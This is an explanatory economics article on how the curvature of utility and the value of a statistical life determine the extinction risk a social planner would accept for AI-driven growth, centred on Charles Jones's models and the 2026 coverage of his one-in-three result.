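# Diminishing marginal utility of consumption and the extinction risk worth accepting for AI growth

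## What the curvature of utility is and why it matters for AI risk

Economists who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to treat its development as a gamble, because it may multiply living standards but may also kill everyone. How much risk is worth accepting depends on how much good the extra consumption would do, where consumption is the value of the goods and services a person uses in a year. If a tenfold rise in consumption would make life enormously better, a society might reasonably run a considerable risk to get it. But if a rich society already has most of the benefit that consumption can bring, it would be risking everyone's lives for a small gain. The curvature of utility measures how fast further consumption loses its value as people grow richer, and economists usually write it as a single number, γ (gamma).

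*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) uses simple models to calculate how much extinction risk is worth accepting for AI-driven growth. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, starts from the possibility that AI could raise living standards more than electricity did and be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He adds that the AI most likely to transform the economy is also the most likely to threaten human survival. The acceptable risk depends heavily on γ, the curvature of utility. In his simplest model, a one-in-three chance of extinction is worth accepting at one common value of γ. Since writing the paper, Jones has taken leave from Stanford to work at the AI developer Anthropic, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics.

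### Utility and the value of an extra dollar

Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham took it to measure happiness, while most decision theorists today take it to measure a person's preferences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Models of AI and growth add up utility across people, so their notion of utility is closer to Bentham's. Marginal utility is the wellbeing that one more unit of consumption adds.

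The idea that marginal utility falls as people get richer goes back at least to the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. In a 1738 Latin paper, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), he imagined a very poor man holding a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket pays 10,000 on average, but Bernoulli thought the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. The ticket is the same for both men, so the difference must lie in what the money does for each of them. He proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already has, so someone with twice the wealth gets half as much utility from an extra ducat. Adding up many such small gains produces a logarithmic curve.

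Risk aversion follows directly from diminishing marginal utility. Bernoulli described two players with 100 ducats each who stake 50 on a fair game. Neither expects to lose money, but on his rule an even chance of ending with 50 or 150 ducats is worth only the square root of 50 × 150, a little under 87 ducats. Each player therefore loses the equivalent of more than 13 ducats by playing. Bernoulli allowed exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. The prisoner will value the second sum more than a poorer man would. Bernoulli thought such cases exceedingly rare and set them aside.

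His paper also reprints a 1728 letter in which the Geneva mathematician Gabriel Cramer had reached much the same idea. Both men were trying to explain a coin game in which the prize doubles with every toss until heads appears. The average winnings are infinite, yet no sensible person would pay 20 ducats to play. Cramer first solved the puzzle by assuming that utility has a ceiling, so that no sum above roughly 17 million ducats would please him more than 17 million. He then reasoned that 100 million surely brings more satisfaction than 10 million, though not ten times as much, and tried a square-root rule instead. Neither that rule nor Bernoulli's logarithm has a ceiling. The AI calculation also depends on whether utility has one.

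Most modern models use a function that contains Bernoulli's rule as a special case. Its name is CRRA utility, for constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), when γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c, when γ = 1

Here c is consumption, with today's average set to 1, and ū is a constant that matters only when the problem includes death. Marginal utility is c^(−γ), so a one percent rise in consumption lowers it by about γ percent. This is why economists also call γ the elasticity of marginal utility. "Constant" means that γ is the same for rich and poor people, which economists assume largely for convenience.

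Doubling a person's consumption multiplies the value of an extra dollar by 2^(−γ). For four values of γ, the table shows this factor, the value of an extra dollar after a tenfold rise in consumption, and the certain sum worth as much as Bernoulli's even chance of 50 or 150 ducats.

| γ | Utility | Worth of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Worth after a tenfold rise | Certain sum as good as 50 or 150 ducats |
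|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ū + c | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | ū + log c | 1/2 | 1/10 | 87 |
| 2 | ū − 1/c | 1/4 | 1/100 | 75 |
| 3 | ū − 1/(2c²) | 1/8 | 1/1,000 | 67 |

With γ = 0, an extra dollar is worth the same to everybody and only average winnings matter. The gap between γ = 1 and γ = 2 looks modest in the column for one doubling, but it grows with every further doubling. Under log utility (γ = 1), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, about 0.69 units. With γ = 2, the first doubling adds 1/2, the next 1/4 and the one after that 1/8, so even endless doublings would add only 1 in total. The total gain has a ceiling like this whenever γ is above 1, but not otherwise.

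### One number for risk, time and inequality

In the standard models, γ sets how much people dislike risk (as in the last column of the table), how reluctant they are to let consumption vary over time, and how averse they are to inequality between people. Leaving impatience aside, someone who expects to be twice as rich later will give up a dollar now only for at least 2^γ dollars then, which is two dollars at γ = 1 and eight at γ = 3. The same calculation applies to inequality, where a dollar for one person counts as much as 2^γ dollars for someone who consumes twice as much.

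A survey question by Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, makes the third job concrete. They asked Americans to picture two families, one with the respondent's own income and one with twice as much, and to say whether $1,000 for the first would make a bigger difference than $4,000 for the second. A respondent who finds the two gifts equal has a γ of 2. One who needs the richer family to receive $8,000 before the gifts balance has a γ of 3. (The conversion treats both gifts as small next to the families' incomes, which $8,000 may not be.)

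Governments use the time version to decide whether a public project is worth its cost. Under the Ramsey rule, the return a project must beat equals a rate of pure impatience plus γ times the growth rate of consumption. At two percent growth, raising γ from 1 to 2 adds two percentage points to the required return, enough to rule out many projects whose benefits come late. *Non identical quadruplets* (2015) estimated the elasticity for this use and found reason to question the British government's guidelines.

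Because γ describes attitudes to risk, to inequality between people and to inequality over time, researchers often apply evidence about one to another. They can end up using an estimate of how people choose between safe and risky jobs to decide how much the present should sacrifice for the future. Jones calls γ a coefficient of risk aversion, and his fuller model also uses it to compare consumption in different years. The formula permits this, but survey evidence gives it little support. Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues (2009), in *Siblings, not triplets*, asked more than 3,000 people about all three attitudes and found them only weakly correlated. They warned against using evidence on risk or inequality between people to decide how consumption should change over time. In the survey by Kimball and colleagues, which also covered parents' gifts to grown children, the median γ ranged from 0.6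 to 13.2 depending on the kind of choice, and was lowest for choices over time. The sample was only 278 people and the questions were hypothetical and hard, but confusion alone is unlikely to explain so wide a range.

It is not obvious whether the γ used in a decision about AI should reflect attitudes to risk, time or inequality. The chance of extinction points to risk, but the gains would arrive over decades and go to people with very different incomes. Economists have built models with separate parameters for attitudes to risk and to time, but a single γ remains the usual starting point.

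### Expected utility, the social planner and death

The models compare a gamble with a sure thing using expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. Carrying it gives a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home gives 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, for an expected utility of 4, so the walker should take it. Suppose the utilities were instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking without it in the sun. The outcomes would rank in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. The choice depends on the sizes of the gaps in utility between outcomes as well as their order, and γ describes those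 gaps for consumption.

Expected utility theory weights each outcome in proportion to its probability. *How to value a person's life* says that a 1-in-10,000 risk of losing one's life is 1/10,000 as bad as losing it. Expected utility remains the prevailing theory of rational choice, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on its rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists unbounded value and risk aversion among the main challenges to it. Both are relevant to a gamble that could end in enormous wealth or extinction.

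For a decision that affects everybody, economists imagine a social planner who maximises the expected sum of everyone's wellbeing. In Jones's version, the planner adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date, including people not yet born, and gives later dates somewhat less weight. This is a strong assumption, and Nicolas Bernoulli, the cousin who had posed the coin game, objected to one part of it as early as 1732. He wrote that the new rule suited a man weighing his own prospects, but that a third person judging those prospects as a matter of equity was in a different position. The modern worry is that if utility only records each person's preferences, nothing fixes how one person's units convert into another's.

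The planner also treats a ten percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of ten percent of the population, because each person faces the same odds either way. Jones concedes that many people would consider the risk of extinction much worse, and that their view could justify more caution. An average also doesn't represent everyone. In an interview with Gilson (2024), *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, Jones pointed out that an extra thousand dollars helps a poor person far more than a rich one, so poorer countries might tolerate more of AI's risks than the United States would.

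To apply this to extinction, we need to assign a utility to death. *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy* (Rosen, 1988) lets p be the probability of survival, a(c) the utility of living with consumption c, and M the utility of being dead. Expected utility is then p·a(c) + (1 − p)·M. Subtracting M from the utility of both states doesn't change any choice and leaves p·u(c), where u(c) = a(c) − M is the difference in utility between living and being dead. This sets the utility of death to zero, which is only a choice of where the scale starts.

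The difference in utility between life and death is separate from the curvature of utility, as an example with made-up numbers shows. If life today scores 6, life after a successful gamble scores 8, and death scores 0, the gamble breaks even when 8p = 6, where p is the chance of survival. That means a 25 percent chance of death. Adding 10 to all three scores leaves the break-even risk at 25 percent. Adding 10 to only the two living states lowers it to 11 percent, although a successful gamble still gains 2 units. Hall and Jones (2004) observe in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* that adding a constant to utility doesn't affect people's choices in most economic problems, because nobody in those problems can die. When length of life is at stake, the constant determines how much a person will give up to go on living.

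That constant is ū. When γ is above one, the consumption term in the CRRA formula is negative at every level of consumption. It equals −1, for example, when γ = 2 and consumption is at today's average. If death has a utility of zero, then without ū the planner would rate everyone as better off dead and would welcome extinction. So ū must be large enough to make the utility of ordinary life positive. It measures how good it is to be alive, and economists infer it from what people pay to avoid small risks of death.

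Fixing ū at one level of consumption has odd consequences at others. Jones chooses it so that a year of life for an average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year, is worth six years of that consumption. At γ = 2, this makes ū equal to 7, so utility is negative for anyone living on less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. At γ = 3, the threshold is about $11,000. Billions of people live on less than that and plainly do not regard their lives as worse than death. Log utility mostly avoids this problem, with a threshold near $100. The AI question concerns people getting richer, so these failures at low incomes do not refute a high γ at high incomes. They are, however, a reason for caution in applying a formula fitted at one income to incomes ten or fifty times higher.

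## How the curvature sets the acceptable risk in theoretical models

Suppose a society can take one gamble on AI. If the gamble succeeds, everyone's consumption rises at once to a new level and stays there. If it fails, everyone dies. As in the earlier example of lives scored 6 and 8, society breaks even when the chance of survival times the utility of the richer life equals the utility of life today, so

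risk cutoff = 1 − u(today)/u(after)

The risk cutoff is the highest probability of extinction at which the gamble still raises expected welfare.

### A one-off gamble

The formula requires a measure of how good life is today. This is v, the value of a year of life in years of consumption, which Jones sets at six for the average American. If utility is scaled so that one more unit of consumption today adds one unit of utility, life today has a utility of 6. Log utility is then 6 + log c, and γ = 2 gives 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Both curves pass through 6 at today's consumption with the same slope, so they give the same value for life now and about the same value for a small raise, and differ substantially only for large gains.

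The cutoffs below are plain arithmetic from the formula and do not come from Jones's paper.

| Consumption after a successful gamble | Cutoff, log utility (γ = 1) | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 55 times | 40% | 14% | 8% |
| Infinite | 100% | 14% | 8% |

Log utility and γ = 2 give nearly the same acceptable extinction risk for a doubling of consumption. At γ = 2, that doubling justifies a risk of 7.7 percent, and no gain in consumption, however large, justifies more than 14.3 percent. The first doubling therefore accounts for over half of the maximum acceptable risk. Going from 55 times today's consumption to infinity adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the acceptable risk.

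The 14.3 percent comes from a short calculation. When γ is above 1, the constant ū in the CRRA formula is the most utility that anyone can reach, and setting today's utility to v makes ū equal to v + 1/(γ − 1). Putting ū into the cutoff formula as the utility of infinite consumption gives

highest possible cutoff = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v)

With v = 6, this limit is 1/7 at γ = 2 and 1/13 at γ = 3. It doesn't depend on the technology, so an AI that made everyone a thousand times richer would justify practically the same risk as one that made them a million times richer. A society that valued its years of life more highly would accept less risk. At v = 10 and γ = 2, the limit drops to 1/11, or about 9 percent.

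Log utility has no such limit, but the acceptable risk rises only slowly towards 100 percent as consumption grows. A planner with log utility would need consumption to rise 403-fold to accept a 50 percent chance of extinction, and by a factor of nearly 3 × 10²³ to accept a 90 percent chance. With γ = 0.5, where marginal utility falls more slowly, a 16-fold gain is enough for the 50 percent chance and a 784-fold gain for the 90 percent chance. Whether utility has a ceiling is therefore decisive for the risk worth accepting when gains are infinite, but for gains that anyone can picture, the acceptable risk depends on how quickly the curve flattens.

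### Running a dangerous technology year by year

Jones set out two models of the problem in 2023 as a working paper, from which the figures below come, and published a journal version in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the first model society chooses how long to use a powerful AI, and every year of use brings both growth and danger. Using it for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate. The probability that humanity survives is e^(−δT), where δ (delta) is the risk of extinction per year. The planner picks the T that maximises

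e^(−δT) · u(e^(gT))

One more year of AI brings a probability δ of losing everything, which costs δ·u(c). It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g·c·u′(c), where u′(c) is marginal utility. The planner should carry on as long as the second amount is larger and stop when the two are equal. Rearranging gives Jones's rule, which is to run the AI until

v(c) = u(c)/(c·u′(c)) = g/δ

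The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, for people at consumption level c. It starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because their lives become more pleasant while an extra percent of consumption adds less to their well-being. The right side is a benefit–cost ratio for the AI. Population size and the planner's discount rate cancel out because each scales the gains and losses equally.

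Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. The planner stops using AI when v(c) reaches the ratio of growth to risk, which is 10. Under log utility, v(c) is 6 + log c, which reaches 10 when consumption is about 55 times today's. That takes 40 years, over which the chance of extinction is 33 percent. With γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after four and a half years, when consumption is only 57 percent above today's.

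| γ | Consumption at the stopping point (1% annual risk) | Years of AI use | Total risk of extinction | Years of AI use if the annual risk is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% | 0 |

To keep the algebra simple, Jones has all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. T is therefore better read as how hard society pushes the technology than as a number of years. The gain in the log case is hard to imagine. For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870, and living standards in the United States are around 50 times those of the poorest countries.

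In the last column, doubling the annual risk from 1 to 2 percent takes the log planner from 40 years of AI to none. The ratio g/δ falls to 5, while the value of life, v, is already 6, so even the first year isn't worth the risk. This is true at every γ in the table, because the decision to start depends only on v, and the curvature affects only when to stop. Use falls steeply but continuously as the risk rises. Jones's rule gives the log planner 20 years at an annual risk of 1.25 percent, a little under seven years at 1.5 percent, and none from 1.67 percent upwards.

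Jones calls his two values for the annual risk "completely made up", and the growth rate is a generous guess. Halving g has the same effect on the ratio as doubling δ, so an AI that produced 5 percent growth at a 1 percent annual risk would also stay switched off. Jones has since given reasons to doubt rapid growth in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), which describes production as a chain of tasks in which the slowest ones, the "weak links", hold back the rest. He points out that a desktop computer today is almost 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the 1970s, but economists are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to choose the data, build the model and decide what to test. He expects an outcome between business as usual and a great acceleration, and thinks growth might exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links.

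Jones does not report what happens when the AI is safer than he assumed. Under log utility, his rule makes the total risk rise as the annual risk falls, because the planner uses a safer AI for so much longer. At an annual risk of 0.5 percent, the planner runs the AI for 140 years and accepts a 50 percent chance of extinction. As the annual risk approaches zero, the total approaches 63 percent. With γ = 2, the total risk never exceeds about 5.4 percent, whatever the growth rate or annual risk, and past that peak it declines as the AI gets safer. At an annual risk of 0.1 percent, the planner stops after 27 years, having run a total risk of under 3 percent.

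The planner could also have the wrong γ, and here underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. If γ is really 2 but the planner assumes log utility (γ = 1) and runs the AI for 40 years, the mistake is as bad, compared with stopping at the right time, as an extra 23 percent chance of extinction with nothing in return. If log utility is right but the planner stops after four and a half years, the lost growth is as bad as an extra 8 percent chance. Someone unsure between the two values therefore has some reason to lean towards the more cautious γ = 2, but the choice also depends on how likely each value is.

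Greater curvature also widens the disagreement between rich and poor about how much risk to accept. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 13 years of consumption to someone who consumes twice the American average, but only 2.5 to someone who consumes half of it. The richer person would refuse the AI even at a 1 percent annual extinction risk. The poorer person would accept it even at 2 percent, until their consumption reached six-sevenths of today's average. Under log utility, the two values are 6.7 and 5.3, so both people would accept the AI at 1 percent and refuse it at 2 percent.

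### Growth over time and infinite consumption

The first model assumes no growth without AI. Jones's second model assumes growth of 2 percent a year without AI, the United States average for the past 150 years, and spreads the gains from AI over time. The risk now comes all at once, when society adopts the AI. Everyone either dies immediately or survives to enjoy faster growth with no further risk. This choice appears as "The Oppenheimer Question" in slides for a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which issued the working paper.

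The planner's effective discount rate, r, is the rate of impatience minus the birth rate plus the mortality rate. Births lower it because they add future people whose wellbeing counts, and deaths raise it because they remove people. Jones sets impatience minus births at 1 percent and mortality at 1 percent, so r is 2 percent.

The case of γ = 2 is easy to work through. Utility in any year is 7 − 1/c. A constant 7 a year for ever, discounted at rate r, is worth 7/r. The shortfall 1/c starts at 1 and shrinks at the growth rate g, so its discounted total is 1/(r + g). Total welfare per person alive today is therefore

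7/r − 1/(r + g)

Without AI this is 350 − 25 = 325. With AI and 10 percent growth it is 350 − 8.3, or about 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, which is 4.9 percent. If AI brought a singularity, the limiting case in which consumption becomes infinite at once, the shortfall would vanish and welfare would be exactly 350. The cutoff would then be 7.1 percent. The same steps for other values of γ produce Jones's results:

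| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | Singularity | 10% growth and mortality halved | Singularity and mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Jones uses γ = 1.01 to stand in for log utility, since his formula for this model requires γ to be above 1. Exact log utility gives 36 percent for the fast-growth case, so little is lost. The figures for γ = 2 and 3 are lower than the 14 and 8 percent of the one-off gamble because people who decline the AI will still get richer. For a singularity with unchanged mortality, the cutoff is the earlier ceiling multiplied by a second fraction:

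1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r)

Here g₀ is the ordinary growth rate. At γ = 2, the second fraction is one-half, which reduces 1/7 to 1/14, because ordinary growth would deliver half the discounted benefit of infinite wealth if people waited. At γ = 3, ordinary growth would deliver two-thirds of it.

If AI raised growth to 5 percent instead of 10, the cutoff would halve from 36 to 18 percent under log utility and fall from 4.9 to 3.2 percent at γ = 2. High curvature therefore makes the cutoff less sensitive to how much AI can raise growth, which nobody knows, but makes it depend on γ, which is also uncertain.

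The singularity column shows the difference between a bounded and an unbounded utility function. If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption has infinite utility, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite outcome. The cutoff is then 100 percent, meaning the planner accepts any gamble short of certain extinction. Bernoulli and Cramer met the same problem in the coin game. Jones finds the result "unappealing" and notes that much of the economic literature uses values of γ above 1. His reaction is understandable, but it isn't a measurement of γ. One could equally reject the idea that consumption can become infinite, or the rule that a planner must multiply utilities by probabilities however extreme they are.

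The jump at γ = 1 is smaller than the contrast between 100 percent and a ceiling suggests. At γ = 1.01 utility is bounded, but consumption would have to double a hundred times to deliver half of the possible gain. In practice, a person with this γ behaves as if utility were logarithmic, and Jones's 93 percent for a singularity reflects benefits far beyond any economy one could describe. The weak-link argument in Jones's 2026 article is another reason to treat the infinite case as a test of the mathematics. In its simplest version, total output stays finite even if machines produce unlimited output on the tasks they can do, because some necessary task remains slow.

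### Longer lives and the weight of the future

Halving the mortality rate raises the cutoff at γ = 2 from 4.9 to 29 percent. Extra consumption can't raise the value of a year of life above 7, however rich people become, but lower mortality adds years, and the planner counts each of them in full. In Jones's example, AI cuts mortality from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and lowers the effective discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent. A constant 7 a year is then worth 467 instead of 350. After a small deduction for the years before people become very rich, welfare with AI is 458, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2 percent, the cutoff would still be 26 percent, so longer lives account for nearly all of it. Jones explains that mortality and extinction are "in the same units", so the planner is trading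 one risk of death against another, and the curvature of utility hardly matters.

Jones acknowledges that a doubling of life expectancy is a large assumption, but much smaller medical gains would still matter. If AI cut mortality by only a tenth, from 1 to 0.9 percent a year, the same calculation gives a cutoff of 9.7 percent at γ = 2, about twice the figure for growth alone. Some of the benefit in the model comes from a larger population, since the birth rate stays fixed while fewer people die. Jones gives another example to show that a high cutoff does not require permanently faster population growth. If the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live, a planner who does not discount the future would accept a 50 percent risk of extinction. That planner is still counting total years lived, and the doubled lifespan eventually doubles the number of people alive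 at any time. Someone who cares more about humanity continuing than about the total number of life-years would be less willing to accept that risk.

Caring more about the distant future lowers the acceptable risk if AI only raises consumption, but raises it if AI also extends life. Jones lowers the effective discount rate without AI from 2 percent to 0.55 percent. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, the cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction now destroys a future that counts for more. In this case, the acceptable risk approaches zero as the rate does. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff at γ = 2 rises to 91 percent, and it is almost as high at γ = 3.

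The 91 percent figure is fragile because it comes almost entirely from dividing by a discount rate close to zero. Halving mortality lowers the effective discount rate from 0.55 to 0.05 percent, which makes a constant stream of utility eleven times as valuable, so the acceptable risk is 1 − 1/11, or 91 percent. The figure also requires the lower mortality, and the population growth that comes with it, to last for many centuries.

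Jones's models leave out the possibility of waiting, though he notes that investment in AI safety might reduce the danger and that society might do best to delay until it has. His second model can be used to calculate when waiting is better. Suppose AI would become completely safe after ten more years of ordinary growth. If AI would bring 10 percent growth but no medical gains, a planner with γ = 2 should wait if the risk of going ahead now exceeds 1.6 percent, even though going ahead is better than never using AI at any risk below 4.9 percent. With log utility, these two thresholds are 6.6 and 36 percent. If AI would also halve mortality, the threshold for waiting at γ = 2 rises to 5.8 percent, because people would die during the delay who might have lived.

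### The 2026 dispute over the one-in-three figure

In late June 2026, when it became known that Jones was joining Anthropic, the log-utility result of his 2023 paper began to circulate as a statement of what he thought humanity should do. In *Chad Jones, economist who'll be joining Anthropic*, Andrea Miotti (2026), founder of the campaign group ControlAI, quoted Jones's sentence that with log utility it is optimal to accept a 1 in 3 chance of ending human existence for a 2/3 chance of a 55-fold rise in living standards. Miotti kept the words "with log utility" but did not mention that γ = 2 lowers the acceptable risk to 4 percent.

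Other outlets picked up the story from a *Financial Times* piece on Jones's research. The Russian site PlayGround.ru, which mostly covers video games, said in its headline that an Anthropic economist had called the risk of humanity's disappearance "optimal". Info San Pedro, an Argentine local news site, went further than Miotti. Its article, *Riesgo de extinción a cambio de vivir mucho mejor*, opened with the same sentence from the paper but cut the words about log utility, and it did not mention γ. It did describe the calculation as a theoretical exercise, not a prediction.

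The missing condition is easy to find in the original. Jones contrasts log utility with γ = 2 in the introduction, before presenting any model, and in the paragraph after the famous sentence he explains that a planner with log utility would shut the AI down at a 2 percent annual risk. He also writes that the paper does not aim for an exact answer. The Princeton webinar series Markus Academy (2023) linked the one-in-three chance to log utility even in a four-bullet summary of a talk Jones gave in May 2023.

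Jones's job at Anthropic raises a separate question about conflict of interest. The working paper stated that he had nothing to disclose, and it came out more than two years before the move. *AI and Our Economic Future* came out closer to the move, in the symposium on AI that Taylor (2026) announced in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*. According to the author's note in a Chinese translation of the article, Anthropic contacted him after it had reached proofs. His leave and his paid job at the company were to start on 30 June 2026. The timing makes it unlikely that the job influenced the 2023 results, and anyone can check the tables with a calculator. It is harder to check whether the job influenced which assumptions he emphasised, but the paper gives the cautious cases at least as much room as the log case.

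In September the economist Justin Wolfers, who writes Platypus Economics, explained the argument to a general audience and disclosed that Jones was a friend. He presented log utility as one standard assumption, then asked readers to suppose that material abundance eventually stops improving life much, as a fifth slice of pizza does little for someone already full. In that case a large risk of extinction looks terrible, and even small risks start to look bad. Wolfers has people 45 times richer after 40 years of 10 percent growth, while Jones has them 55 times richer, because Wolfers compounds the growth annually and Jones compounds it continuously.

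Wolfers also discussed medical progress, which most of the June coverage left out. It complicates any defence of Jones's paper as cautious, including the objection that the press should have quoted the result for γ = 2, because that result depends on whether AI also extends life. With growth alone, the acceptable risk is about 4 or 5 percent. If AI also doubles life expectancy, the acceptable risk is 29 percent, close to the one in three that caused the outcry.

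## Evidence from what people pay to avoid death

The risk cutoffs calculated so far assume that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Economists estimate this figure, v, from how much money people accept to take small extra risks of dying, or pay to avoid them. The same evidence is relevant to γ, because if richer people pay far more than poorer people for the same reduction in risk, the value of an extra dollar must fall quickly as incomes rise.

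### Estimating the value of a statistical life

In a hypothetical example from Platypus Economics, 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and the reduction in risk would save one of them on average, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) in this group is $10 million. This figure scales up what people would pay to avoid a very small risk, and it doesn't imply that any of them would agree to die for $10 million.

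Economists estimate many of these prices from wages. If two jobs are identical except that one pays $1,000 more a year and carries an extra 1-in-10,000 annual chance of death, the workers who take it are accepting $1,000 for the risk, which implies a VSL of $10 million. Real jobs differ in many ways, so researchers use data on thousands of workers to estimate how pay varies with the fatality rate of an industry or occupation, after adjusting for education, experience and other influences. Other studies look at purchases such as smoke alarms, helmets and safer cars, or survey people about what they would pay for a given reduction in risk.

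The wage premium for danger is small and hard to separate from pay for a job's other drawbacks. At a VSL of $10 million, an extra annual death risk of 1 in 25,000 is worth $400, which is one percent of a $40,000 salary. Dangerous jobs are often also dirty, noisy or far from home, and a study that doesn't adjust for this will overestimate the VSL. Other biases lower the estimate. Workers with better prospects tend to give up some extra pay for a safer job, and people who mind danger least end up in the most dangerous jobs. Workers may also misjudge the risks they face.

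A purchase usually gives only a lower limit on what the buyer would pay to avoid death, since someone who buys a smoke alarm for $30 might have paid $300. Platypus Economics estimates that Americans spend about $6 billion a year on airbags, which save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life. That figure is the cost of saving a life, and because the law requires airbags, it is weak evidence of what drivers would have paid.

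Surveys can include retired people and others whom wage studies miss, but respondents don't actually pay, and they often name similar sums for very different reductions in risk. Someone who offers $500 for a reduction of 1 in 10,000 and also for one of 2 in 10,000 has a VSL of $5 million by the first answer and $2.5 million by the second. Selective publication also raises the average published estimate, because researchers tend to discard negative VSLs, which make no sense, but keep high ones that are equally mistaken.

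American agencies need a single figure despite these problems. The U.S. Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Its *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (2013) set the figure at $9.1 million for 2012, based on studies from the preceding years, and the department has since raised it in line with prices and real incomes. Agreement between agencies is weaker evidence than it looks, because they borrow from one another. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, took its figure of $12.5 million, in 2022 dollars, from the transport department (Houser and Sunstein, 2024, *Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life*). Agencies also disagree about whose lives the figure should cover. In 2023 the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing children's lives at twice the adult figure. W. Kip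 Viscusi, a leading researcher on the VSL, objected that the commission's approach had no sound rationale, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

### From a statistical life to a year of life

Jones starts from a VSL of about $10 million for a 40-year-old American who can expect to live another 40 years, or $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption in his calculation is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth 6.25 years of consumption, which he rounds to 6. This makes the constant ū equal to 6 under log utility, 7 at γ = 2 and 6.5 at γ = 3.

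The estimate of v depends on the discount rate and on the figures used for consumption and the VSL. Dividing by 40 treats a year of life at age 79 as worth as much today as the coming year. If people discount later years at 3 percent, the 40 years count as about 23, and the same VSL implies a v of nearly 11. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses consumption of $56,000 per person for 2023, which with a $10 million VSL would make v about 4.5. But the transport department's VSL for 2023 was $13.2 million, and using both newer figures gives a v of 5.9. Six is therefore a reasonable central value, though 4 and 10 are both defensible.

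The table shows the acceptable risk of extinction at each of these values, using the formulas of the previous section.

| Gamble | v = 4 | v = 6 | v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption rises tenfold at once, γ = 1 | 37% | 28% | 19% |
| Consumption rises tenfold at once, γ = 2 | 18% | 13% | 8% |
| Consumption becomes infinite at once, γ = 2 | 20% | 14% | 9% |
| Growth rises from 2 to 10 percent a year, γ = 1 | 44% | 36% | 27% |
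| Growth rises from 2 to 10 percent a year, γ = 2 | 6.9% | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Yearly use at 10% growth and 1% annual risk, γ = 1 | 45% | 33% | 0 |
| Yearly use at 10% growth and 1% annual risk, γ = 2 | 8% | 4% | 0 |

In the first five rows, raising v from its lowest value to its highest roughly halves the acceptable risk. When AI raises growth to 10 percent, the choice between γ = 1 and γ = 2 matters much more, changing the acceptable risk by a factor of six to nine. The last two rows behave differently because the planner uses AI only while the ratio of growth to annual risk, which is 10 here, exceeds v. Jones's one-in-three result becomes 45 percent if a year of life is worth four years of consumption, and zero if it is worth ten. The result therefore depends on an uncertain estimate of the VSL as well as on log utility.

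### What happens without this step

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question but do not calibrate their model to the VSL. They consider "transformative AI", which could do every economically valuable task better than people, and calculate the highest probability of immediate extinction that a social planner would accept in order to get it. Their utility function is

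u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

where θ is the same parameter as γ. Utility is zero when C equals 1, and they also give death a utility of zero. They describe C as consumption relative to a minimum needed for subsistence, so a person at that minimum is indifferent between living and dying. This fixes the value of life without any evidence on what people pay to avoid death. The more times today's consumption exceeds the minimum, the more valuable life becomes, and when γ is above 1 the effect is very large.

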